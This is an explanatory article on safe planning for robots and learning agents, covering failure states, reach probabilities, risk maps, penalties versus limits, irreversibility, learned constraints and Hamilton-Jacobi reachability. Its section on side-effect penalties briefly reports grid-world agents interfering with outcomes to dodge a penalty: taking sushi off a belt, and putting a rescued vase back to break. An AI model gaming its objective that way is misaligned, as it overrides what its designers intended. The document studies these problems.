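# Failure costs, reachability and risk maps in safe planning for agents

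## Background on planning, failure states and risk

Safe planning is the study of how an agent can pursue a goal while avoiding outcomes that its designer counts as failures. The agent may be a robot, a car, the controller of a chemical plant or a computer program. Much of the theory comes from control theory and robotics, and the rest comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to behave by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

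An agent that plans around hazards needs to estimate, for each situation it might get into, how bad a failure would be and how likely one is from there. Together, these estimates form a risk map. A robot can use this map to decide how far to stay from a staircase, which detours are worth the time, and when to stop moving.

### A robot crossing a floor

Most of this work describes the planning problem as a Markov decision process, a model from 1950s operations research. A small example has all the parts of this model. A robot stands on a tiled floor, with a drop along the floor's south side. The robot is in the row beside the drop, and its charging station is five tiles east in the same row.

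The *state* is the tile under the robot, and the *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. Suppose the tiles along the edge are slippery. A move north, east or west from an edge tile succeeds with probability 0.95 and sends the robot over the drop with probability 0.05, while a move south always sends it over. Away from the edge, the robot always moves in the chosen direction. A *slip* is a random departure from the chosen move, as can happen on the slippery tiles.

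The *reward* is 100 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else, including a fall, which ends the run. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The state description must therefore include everything that affects those probabilities besides the action. A tile number is enough for a slow robot, but a car's position is not enough, because two cars at the same spot will move differently if their speeds differ.

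To compare policies, we compute the *return* of each run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return of runs that start there.

With γ = 0.9, following the edge takes five moves and earns the reward on the fifth, so the reward is worth 0.9⁴ × 100 = 65.6. The robot survives all five moves with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, which makes the policy's value 0.774 × 65.6 = 50.8. Going inland takes seven moves (one north, five east and one south), which lowers the reward's worth to 0.9⁶ × 100 = 53.1. Only the first of these moves risks a slip, so the value is 0.95 × 53.1 = 50.5.

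A robot that maximises value therefore follows the edge. It gains 0.3 in value but falls on 23 runs in 100 instead of 5. The calculation is correct, but the reward includes no penalty for a fall beyond the lost trip to the charger.

Discounting reduces the weight of distant failures as well as distant rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a fall twenty moves away counts about 12% as much as an immediate one.

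### Where danger begins

A *failure state* is a state that the designer wants the agent never to enter, and the *failure set* is the set of all such states. Failure states are often easy to specify, for example a robot being at the bottom of a drop or a car touching a pedestrian. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that an instruction to avoid these states one step at a time can become impossible to follow, because the agent may reach a state that is not a failure but from which it can no longer avoid one.

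A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a failure but every course of action from it ends in failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian, each able to accelerate, brake or coast. One car has not yet hit the pedestrian but will do so even if it brakes at once, so its state is irrecoverable. The other car still has room to slow down.

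A car can enter an irrecoverable state well before a collision. The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), from a British motoring organisation, lists the official typical figures as 23 metres at 30 mph and 73 metres at 60 mph. If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 mph stops with 17 metres to spare, but one travelling at 60 mph is already in an irrecoverable state, at least a second and a half before the collision.

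The car travels 18 of the 73 metres while the driver reacts and the other 55 while braking. So a car 60 metres from the pedestrian can stop in time if its brakes are already on, but not if the driver has yet to react. A description of the state that left out the driver's reaction would treat these two cases as the same.

The road surface matters too. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends a two-second gap to the vehicle ahead on fast roads, at least twice that on wet roads and up to ten times as much on ice. Its Rule 126 is in effect a rule for staying out of irrecoverable states, since it limits drivers to speeds at which they can stop well within the stretch of road they can see to be clear.

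Thomas and colleagues have the designer list only the failures. Which other states are irrecoverable depends on how the system moves, which the designer often does not know in advance. They therefore assume that once the agent is in an irrecoverable state, failure follows within some fixed number of steps. A planner that has an accurate model and looks at least that far ahead can then foresee the failure in time to avoid it. For the car, the number is the time it takes to stop. The assumption seems reasonable for cars and stumbling robots. It fits less well for a drone that has flown too far to get home on its battery, because the crash may come many minutes after the mistake.

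The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a five-state example in which a spaceship hovers where gravity gets stronger closer to the ground. State 5 is the crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but no amount of thrust can prevent a crash. States 1 to 3 form the viability kernel.

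In state 3, only one action keeps the ship from eventually crashing, and the ship can never climb back to states 1 and 2. If a state is in the kernel, the agent has some way to avoid failure, but it may not take it, and even if it does, it may no longer be able to do anything useful.

All three of those papers define their terms for systems without randomness. Once the agent can slip, there are states where it can't be certain of avoiding failure but failure isn't certain either. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) include a state in the kernel only if some policy avoids failure from it with probability one. No edge tile on the robot's floor meets that condition, since even the best move carries a 5 per cent chance of a fall. Yet the edge tiles are hardly irrecoverable, because a robot that heads north gets away from them 19 times in 20.

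*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test. A state is viable if some policy keeps the agent out of the failure set for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer picks T and δ. The paper uses a finite T because it allows disturbances of any size, which make it impossible to guarantee safety over an infinite future. By this test, the robot's starting tile is viable for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.01.

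They describe the unviable states, those outside their kernel, as ones where failure is unavoidable with high probability. Their formula implies only that even the best policy fails there with probability above δ, which may be just 5 per cent, as it is for the robot.

Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that the word "safe" is problematic here. They call every state outside the failure set safe, so the car at 60 mph is safe until it collides. Thomas and colleagues call the same car unsafe. A claim that an agent "stays in safe states" can therefore mean either that the agent has not failed yet or that it can still avoid failing.

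### Two meanings of risk

"Risk" is just as ambiguous, and its two common meanings can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

Much of the literature on "risk-sensitive" decisions is about how far the return from a single run may depart from the average. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, list the usual criteria as exponential utility (a transformation of the return that can penalise variation), measures related to variance, and percentiles of performance. Other authors optimise the worst possible return.

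Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, mean something else by the word. They start from a set Φ of "error states", their name for failure states, and define the risk of a state x under a policy π as the probability that a run from x ends up in Φ:

ρ^π(x) = P(xᵢ ∈ Φ for some i | x₀ = x)

This is the *reach probability*. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a harmless final state such as the charger. In every other state, it depends on the policy.

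The two meanings of risk can give opposite results for the same policy. A robot that walks straight off the edge gets a return of 0 on every run, so its variance is zero, the lowest possible, but its probability of reaching a failure state is 1. Comparing worst outcomes does not help either, because following the edge and going inland have the same worst outcome, a fall on the first move. Geibel and Wysotzki report the same pattern in their own grid example, where a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no more variance than one that headed for the goal.

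Geibel and Wysotzki give two reasons against treating failure simply as a large negative reward in the return an agent maximises. The first is ethical. In their example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high, the return is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to mix the cost of an explosion into that figure when lives are at stake. The second is practical. A large negative reward will generally keep an optimal policy away from the error states, but the probability of entering one remains unknown, so an operator can't tell whether it is below a chosen threshold.

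The example of the robot's floor supports these points. If the designer subtracts 3 from the reward for a fall, the inland route becomes the better one, and it is still better if the designer subtracts 3,000. The reach probability is 5 per cent in both cases. The designer can't read that figure off either penalty and has to calculate or measure it separately.

Penalties can still be useful, but their argument shows that a penalty for failure and a probability of failure are different quantities, and that choosing one does not determine the other. Geibel and Wysotzki then build a learning algorithm that seeks the highest value while keeping the probability of reaching a failure state below a chosen threshold.

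The two meanings are mathematically connected. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding hazardous states, which is the reach-probability view. They rewrite the task of avoiding these states for as long as possible as a problem with an exponential criterion, and solve it with tools from risk-sensitive control.

### The risk map

The *failure cost* is a number that expresses how bad it is to enter a failure state. Reach probability does not measure this. If the failure set contains both a scratched bumper and an injured pedestrian, a 5 per cent chance of either gives the same reach probability.

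A *risk map* assigns to every state the expected failure cost from there. In the simplest case, where all failures are equally bad, that is the failure cost times the reach probability. Let a fall cost the robot's owner 1,000. The edge tiles then have these entries:

| Moves to the charger along the edge | Policy: follow the edge | Policy: go inland first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (the starting tile) | 226 | 50 |
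| 4 | 185 | 50 |
| 3 | 143 | 50 |
| 2 | 98 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

The starting tile scores 226 in one column and 50 in the other, although the tile, the drop and the penalty for a fall are the same in both. A risk map depends on the policy and on the horizon, the number of steps over which one counts failures, and it is hard to interpret unless both are given.

Pairing probability with severity is common outside robotics. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them.

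*Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) proposes a model of human driving that is a closer parallel. The model lays a grid over the road and gives each object on it, such as a tree or a parked car, a cost according to the danger it poses. A second layer represents the driver's belief about where the car may be in the next few seconds. Multiplying the two layers at each grid point and adding up the products gives the driver's perceived risk. The simulated driver tries to hold a desired speed while keeping this risk under a personal threshold, rather than minimising it, so it can wander within a wide lane instead of tracking the centre line.

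Their sum is a single figure for the car's present situation, whereas a risk map has an entry for every state. Unlike a risk map, the sum also depends on what a driver believes about the odds, and the driver can be wrong.

A designer has three instruments for turning such numbers into behaviour:

- A *failure penalty* is a failure cost that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward, so that the agent weighs failure against everything else it wants.
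- A limit, or *cost budget*, caps the expected failure cost or the reach probability separately from the reward, and so, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, stress, it can still permit rare failures.
- A prohibition requires a reach probability of exactly zero, and designers commonly enforce it with a *safety filter*, a process that replaces any proposed action that would take the agent out of the states known to be safe.

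On the robot's floor, a penalty of 3 is enough to make the robot take an inland route, and a 10 per cent limit on the probability of falling rules out following the edge all the way. A ban on any risk of falling cannot be met from the starting tile, because every move from there carries at least a 5 per cent chance of a fall. A designer who insists on the ban must start the robot elsewhere or fix the floor.

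## Specifying the failure states and how bad each one is

The designer has to decide where failure begins, even for a drop at the edge of a floor. Control engineers often define failure as any state x where a function c(x) is negative. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), c is a distance to obstacles that includes a safety margin, so the robot enters the failure set slightly before it touches anything, and a count of its failures will include some near misses.

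### Failures that end the run and failures that recur

A fall ends the robot's run, so it happens at most once, but a robot may slide onto wet varnish and roll off again several times. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, call a task "binary" if a single violation is unacceptable, as with lava or a walking robot that must never fall over. In a "budget" task, the designer tolerates some violations. The best action may then depend on the remaining budget, so the state description has to include that budget as well as the robot's position.

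For failures that can recur, the designer must also choose what to count. Suppose the robot has two routes past a patch of wet varnish. On the first, it slides onto a corner of the patch in 30 runs out of 100 and gets off after one step. On the second, it slides into the middle in 10 runs out of 100 and needs eight steps to get out.

| What the designer charges | Corner route | Middle route | Cheaper route |
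| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on first entry | 0.3 | 0.1 | Middle |
| 1 for every step on the varnish | 0.3 | 0.8 | Corner |

A single penalty on entry is right if one wheel mark means revarnishing the whole floor, while a penalty for each step is right if someone can sand out the marks one at a time. The choice also affects what the robot does once it is on the patch, because with a single entry penalty, leaving quickly doesn't reduce the total.

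The first row of the table is the reach probability, and the second is the expected number of steps in the failure set. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability is never larger than the expected count, because any run that enters the set adds at least one to the count. Keeping the expected count below 0.2 therefore keeps the reach probability below 0.2 as well. The reverse does not hold, since the middle route meets a limit of 0.2 on the probability but far exceeds the same limit on the count.

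Wachi and colleagues describe the probability limit as hard to solve directly, which is one reason to limit a count instead. For a run of T + 1 steps and a tolerated failure probability δ, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each step in the failure set and −δ/(T + 1) to each step outside it. With 50 steps and δ = 0.05, these penalties are 0.999 and −0.001. If the expected total is zero or less, the probability of reaching the failure set is at most 5 per cent. The guarantee is exact without discounting and slightly loose with a discount factor just below 1. The constraint also rejects some policies that meet the 5 per cent limit, for the same reason that a count rejects the middle route.

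Benchmarks mostly limit the sum of an agent's costs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a set of eight simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Some of its costs are binary, such as the cost of exceeding a speed limit, and others grow as the agent goes deeper into a hazard. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. If each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, a robot that speeds on 24 steps of every episode counts as safe. That may be reasonable for speeding, but it would be unacceptable for collisions with people.

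A total cost also doesn't show how the violations are spread over time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight consecutive steps in the forbidden zone and the other with at most three. They consider prolonged violations more harmful than a few occasional ones, and propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch. This makes sense for an overheating motor, but less for a car running red lights. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) instead limits the cost at every step, so that low costs at other steps can't offset a high one.

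*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that counting gives the agent a finer training signal than a single pass-or-fail result for the whole run. Sun and colleagues argue instead for ending the episode as soon as the agent breaks its constraint. They prove that, in tasks without randomness, this leaves the best policy unchanged if the reward for termination is low enough. The agent then spends no time learning how to act after a violation. But it also sees fewer states, which can slow its learning of everything else, and they had to add another technique to compensate.

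### Grades of severity

In the earlier example, a fall cost the robot's owner 1,000. Suppose scuffing a table leg costs 10, and one route has a 20 per cent chance of a scuff while another has a 2 per cent chance of a fall. If we count both events simply as failures, the second route looks ten times safer. When we include the costs, the first route has an expected cost of 2 and the second 20.

Ranking the failures requires only the ratios between their costs. The designer has to decide whether a fall is as bad as a hundred scuffs, but not how either compares with reaching the charger. Money is a workable unit for damage to furniture and robots, but it is much harder to defend for injuries. Geibel and Wysotzki object to combining an explosion and a plant's yield in one measure, and their objection applies equally to combining an explosion and chipped paint.

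A designer who doesn't want to set an explicit exchange rate between harms can limit each one separately. The standard model, a constrained Markov decision process, allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, for example one scuff in ten runs and one fall in ten thousand. The drawback is that an agent maximising reward under these limits gains nothing by reducing either harm further once it is within them, even if a tiny detour would prevent most of the scuffs.

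### Irreversibility as a criterion

It is sometimes easier to recognise what an agent can't undo than to say how bad it is. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built a method called PAINT on this idea. They call a state irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to the states where it normally starts, and they use this rule to define the failure set. A robot arm that has pushed a mug out of its own reach is in such a state. The state is not irrecoverable in the sense used so far, because the arm need never crash.

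PAINT replaces the reward in every irreversible state with R_min − ε, slightly below the task's minimum reward R_min. The agent can't leave, so it receives this reward at every step from then on, for a discounted total of (R_min − ε)/(1 − γ). With R_min = 0, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total is −100. A permanent failure can therefore be penalized either once on entry or at every step, since a penalty of 100 on entry is equivalent here to a penalty of 1 per step forever.

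The agent doesn't know at first which states are irreversible, so a person has to label them. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the first irreversible state in a run. They can do this by binary search, repeatedly labeling the middle state and discarding the half whose labels are then known. A run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels. PAINT trains a classifier on these labels, and the agent asks for help when the classifier estimates that the current state is less than 50% likely to be reversible. A person then resets the agent and labels the new run.

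Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. In a maze with trenches, it needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 visited states, whereas the earlier safe-learning methods they compared it with needed a label for every state. On two tasks with a robot arm, it needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one per 25,000 steps. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

In the maze, the trained classifier also marked every region away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including regions the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because it reduces pointless exploration. In a risk map, however, those labels are errors, and they would carry over to an agent with a different goal in the same maze. PAINT also assumes that the best policy never needs an irreversible step, so it excludes tasks that require one, such as cooking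 an egg.

An agent using PAINT learns about irreversible states by getting stuck in them. That is tolerable when a person can put the mug back, but not when the failure is a car crash. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Whenever the paper's agent is in a state unlike those it has seen, it asks a mentor before acting, and the mentor shows it what to do.

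They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even if mistakes are permanent and nobody resets anything. The proof assumes that lessons from one state carry over to similar ones. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. In ten dimensions the power is about 0.95, so the bound on the average shortfall shrinks very slowly.

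### Learning the forbidden states from demonstrations

Labels are useful only if somebody can recognise a bad state on sight. Inverse constraint learning instead infers the forbidden states from the behaviour of an expert who avoids them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal, and the expert takes the longer one because a lion sits on the shorter one. A learner that knows the reward for arriving quickly, but does not know about the lion, can infer from the detour that something is wrong with the shorter bridge.

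The algorithm starts with no prohibitions and trains a policy to maximise the known reward. It then forbids the states that this policy visits but the expert doesn't, trains a new policy under these prohibitions, and repeats the process, preferring the fewest prohibitions that explain the expert's behaviour. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) removes the need to know the reward, and proves that inferring a reward function from the demonstrations and maximising it can't guarantee safety.

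*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method that learns constraints from expert demonstrations generally recovers a set larger than the failure set. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting a tree is inevitable, and a driver who stays out of all those states never hits a tree. The two rules have the same best policies, so demonstrations can't reveal which one the driver followed. The algorithm marks what the expert never does, so it learns the larger set, which contains both the failure states and the irrecoverable ones. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube and normally calculate it by working backwards from a known failure set.

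The proof assumes a perfect learning algorithm and an expert whose behaviour is varied enough to cover every state that isn't doomed. Qadri and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in a simulation of a car avoiding a round obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations from an agile car and another set from a sluggish one. The learned constraints resembled the calculated tubes and were larger for the sluggish car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations didn't cover.

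The learned set therefore depends on the vehicle that the expert drove. A car at 60 mph needs 55 metres to stop, ignoring the driver's reaction time, so a learner would infer from its driver's demonstrations that 60 mph is forbidden within 55 metres of a pedestrian. If this constraint is transferred to a sports car that can stop in 40 metres, the sports car will avoid driving at 60 mph between 40 and 55 metres from a pedestrian, even though it could do so safely.

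Suppose instead that the new vehicle is a lorry that needs 80 metres to stop. At 60 mph and 60 metres from the pedestrian, it is outside the learned set but can no longer stop in time. A planner that looks ahead with an accurate model of the lorry will predict that braking this late would take it through forbidden states, so it will brake earlier. A simple check on whether the current state is in the learned set will not detect the danger in time. Qadri and colleagues analyse only the planner. They conclude that transfer from a very agile vehicle does no harm, and that other transfers tend to make the new vehicle overcautious or leave it with no acceptable policy.

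Anwar and colleagues reported successful transfer. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged "ant" that was not allowed to cross a certain line, then applied it to a simple point robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both agents performed as well as experts. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated these transfers with a newer method, which did slightly better than the best alternative tested.

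The two findings are compatible. If a robot can stop at once, it can avoid failure from any state outside the failure set, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) notes for one of its test systems. A constraint learned from such a robot therefore reflects nothing specific to its body. Slow walkers near a line are probably close to this case. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the constraint on position alone, so it did not depend on the ant's speed or joint angles.

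Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With the three vehicles above, that would still forbid 60 mph within 40 metres, because the intersection can't be smaller than the most agile vehicle's forbidden set. Even if this works well, it yields a list of forbidden states without showing how bad each one is. If the expert always walked around both the lion and a puddle, the method would not distinguish between them.

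### Charging for lost options

Demonstrations are no help with harms that never came up in them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a cost that requires no list of failures. It charges the agent for making states of the world unreachable, whatever those states are. If s is the current state and s′ is a *baseline*, the state to compare it with, the charge is

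d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states, the sum is over all states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the simplest version R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The designer multiplies d by a weight and subtracts it from the reward. An agent that must break eggs to make an omelette can still do so if the reward is high enough, which a ban on irreversible actions would prevent.

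In a room with three vases, each intact or broken, there are eight possible arrangements if we ignore the robot's position. The robot can reach all eight from the intact room. After it breaks one vase, it can reach four, so the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.875. A cruder measure based only on whether the robot can restore the room gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so once the robot has broken one vase, breaking the others adds no penalty.

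Relative reachability is only somewhat better. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking the first is still 0.5, and the penalty for breaking the other ninety-nine adds up to slightly less than that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. Another remedy is attainable utility preservation, a generalisation of relative reachability that penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses it. With one auxiliary goal per vase, the penalty would be the same for every vase, but the designer would again have to list the vases.

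A penalty for lost states can also make an agent interfere. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the change is irreversible. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for that change, and in the experiment it learned to prevent it by taking the plate off the belt.

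They respond by changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This stops the meddling, but comparing with inaction over the whole run creates a new problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. So they compare with inaction over the latest step only, and include that step's delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both behaviours in their tests.

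The evidence is limited to tiny grid worlds, and the penalty's weight was chosen using a score of the designer's true preferences, which a real designer wouldn't have. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which makes it impractical for much larger environments. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for some tasks. In the paper's example, a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car brings no penalty by comparison.

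*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that these methods protect only the agent's own future options. A robot that locks a door it can unlock again has lost none of its options, even if a person on the other side can't get out.

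## Calculating the probability of reaching failure

If the designer has chosen a failure set and knows the transition probabilities, they can calculate the probability of reaching failure from each state under a given policy by solving a set of equations, one for each state.

Let ρ(s) again be the reach probability of state s, which is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a safe terminal state such as the charger. From any other state the agent takes one step, and because the process is Markov, its chance of failing after that depends only on where it lands. So ρ(s) is the average over the possible next states s′:

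ρ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ρ(s′)

where π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in s. For the robot that follows the edge, the tile next to the charger has ρ = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. The tile before it has 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and three more steps of the same arithmetic give the starting tile's 0.226.

Geibel and Wysotzki prove that ρ is an ordinary value function. They add a dummy end state to the model and assign a cost of 1 when a run moves from a failure state into it. Every other step has cost 0, and the discount factor is 1. A run's total cost is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the average total cost is the probability of failure. Any algorithm that computes or learns values can therefore compute or learn reach probabilities.

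### A walker near a drop

A walker is on a long straight path that ends in a drop, d steps away. It steers away from the drop, but it slips often, so each move takes it one step away with probability 0.8 and one step closer with probability 0.2. The equation is

ρ(d) = 0.2 ρ(d − 1) + 0.8 ρ(d + 1), with ρ(0) = 1.

To fall from distance d, the walker must at some point get one step closer than it is now, then one step closer again, and so on d times. The probability x of ever getting one step closer is the same at every distance, so ρ(d) = x^d. Substituting this gives 0.8x² − x + 0.2 = 0, whose roots are 0.25 and 1.

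Only the smaller root is the reach probability. If the equation is applied repeatedly, starting with a guess of 0 everywhere except at the drop, each entry after n rounds is exactly the probability of falling within n moves. One step from the drop, the entry is 0.2 after one round, 0.232 after three and 0.242 after five, and it approaches 0.25 from below. The reach probability from d steps away is therefore 0.25^d, which is 1 in 16 at two steps and about one in a million at ten.

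If the walker instead steers towards the drop, the two probabilities are swapped and the roots become 1 and 4. Since 4^d cannot be a probability for d > 0, the walker falls with probability 1, however far away it starts. On average, it moves 0.6 of a step closer to the drop with each move.

The probability of reaching the drop from ten steps away is either one in a million or 1, depending on the policy.

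### When to stop the calculation

For large models, programs called model checkers run the same round-by-round calculation, known as value iteration. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), until about a decade earlier the popular model checkers used it to compute only lower bounds and had no sound rule for when to stop. A lower bound on the probability of failure can make a plan look safer than it is.

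The error can be large. Consider a walker that moves toward or away from the drop with probability 0.5 each. It eventually falls from any starting distance, though this may take a very long time. A program that starts with every entry at zero and stops once no entry changes by more than 0.001 in a round will stop after about 480 rounds. For a walker ten steps from the drop, it gives a probability of falling of about 0.65, when the true probability is 1.

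The remedy is a second calculation that starts from 1 everywhere except in the safe terminal states and works downwards. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes both calculations. The true value always lies between their results, so the program can stop when the gap is small enough. But the upper value can get stuck if the agent can stay forever in some group of states. For a robot that stands still, the equation reduces to ρ(s) = ρ(s), which any number satisfies, so an initial guess of 1 stays at 1. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes how to transform the model first so that such groups no longer prevent convergence, without changing the reach probabilities.

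### Which policy to assume

The reach probability under an agent's current policy is the probability that the agent will reach failure if it keeps following that policy. A designer needs it to check a limit such as "at most 10 per cent", and has to recalculate it whenever the policy changes.

The lowest reach probability that any policy can achieve comes from a small change to the equation, which takes the best action in each state in place of the policy's own:

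ρ*(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ*(s′)

On the robot's floor, ρ* is 0.05 on every edge tile, but a robot that follows the edge has a 0.226 probability of reaching failure from the starting tile. A low ρ* means only that some way of acting would probably avoid failure, so a designer who uses it to predict how likely the robot is to fail will be too optimistic.

A more cautious designer can replace chance with an opponent who picks the worst disturbance at every step. Whether this is sensible depends on what the opponent may do. If it may decide when the walker slips, the walker slips every time and falls from any starting distance, even if it steers away. If it only controls a wind that can push the walker back by at most half a step per move, a walker that steers away always gains ground and never falls. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement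 Learning*, warn that planning for the worst case can be too conservative, and consider random disturbances a more reasonable assumption in many settings. But planning for the worst case requires only a bound on the disturbance, and engineers often know how strong a gust can get without knowing how often gusts come.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The standard worst-case calculation for machines that move continuously is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, named after the type of differential equation it solves. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The controller flies one aircraft. The calculation treats the other as the disturbance, and its pilot might do anything the aircraft is capable of.

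The calculation starts from a margin ℓ(x), for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. What matters about a trajectory is the smallest margin along it. The value V(x) is the largest such minimum that the controller can secure from x against the worst disturbance. In discrete time, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it as

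V(x, k) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }

Here k is the time step, u is the control, d is the disturbance, and f gives the next state. At the final step V equals ℓ, and the solver works backwards from there. The disturbance comes after the control in the formula, so it can respond to the controller's choice. Real wind does not respond to the controller, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does.

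At 60 mph, the car needs 55 metres to stop once its brakes are on, ignoring disturbances. If the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead, the car can stop at most 5 metres short of them, so V = 5. If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the margin at that moment is still 40 metres, but even full braking would carry the car 15 metres too far, so V = −15.

The states where V is zero or less form the backward reachable tube. The previous section described this tube for systems without disturbances or a time limit. When both are present, the tube contains every state from which the worst disturbance can force the system into the failure set within the horizon, whatever the controller does. From any other state, some control keeps the system safe for that long.

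With a short horizon, the tube leaves out states from which failure is already unavoidable. The car covers about 24 metres in its first second of full braking, so a tube with a one-second horizon contains only the last 24 metres before the pedestrian at that speed. The horizon must be at least 4.1 seconds, the time the car takes to stop, for the tube to include the full 55 metres.

Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable *set*, which contains the states from which the system is in the failure set exactly at the end of the horizon. The backward reachable set is usually the wrong choice for safety because it can miss earlier failures. For example, a simulated car that has already passed through a pedestrian is no longer in the failure set when the horizon ends.

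V is a margin in metres and doesn't measure how often failure happens. If slips count as a disturbance, every edge tile on the robot's floor is in the tube, whether the robot's chance of falling is 5 per cent or 23 per cent. Multiplying V by a failure cost would make no sense, so a risk map needs a probability.

Ganai and colleagues show that the two calculations are closely related. The worst-case recursion becomes the equation for ρ* if we replace the margin with an indicator that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and average over random outcomes instead of assuming the worst.

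### Making the safety equation learnable

With a fixed horizon, the solver has a known starting point, the final step. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such anchor. It begins with arbitrary guesses and corrects each one using the guesses for neighbouring states. Without disturbances or a time limit, the equation it would use is

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

If a robot is standing still 5 metres from a drop, its next state is its current one, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}. Every number up to 5 satisfies this equation. If the learner's initial guess is −100, no update will correct it.

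Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ. The equation becomes

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

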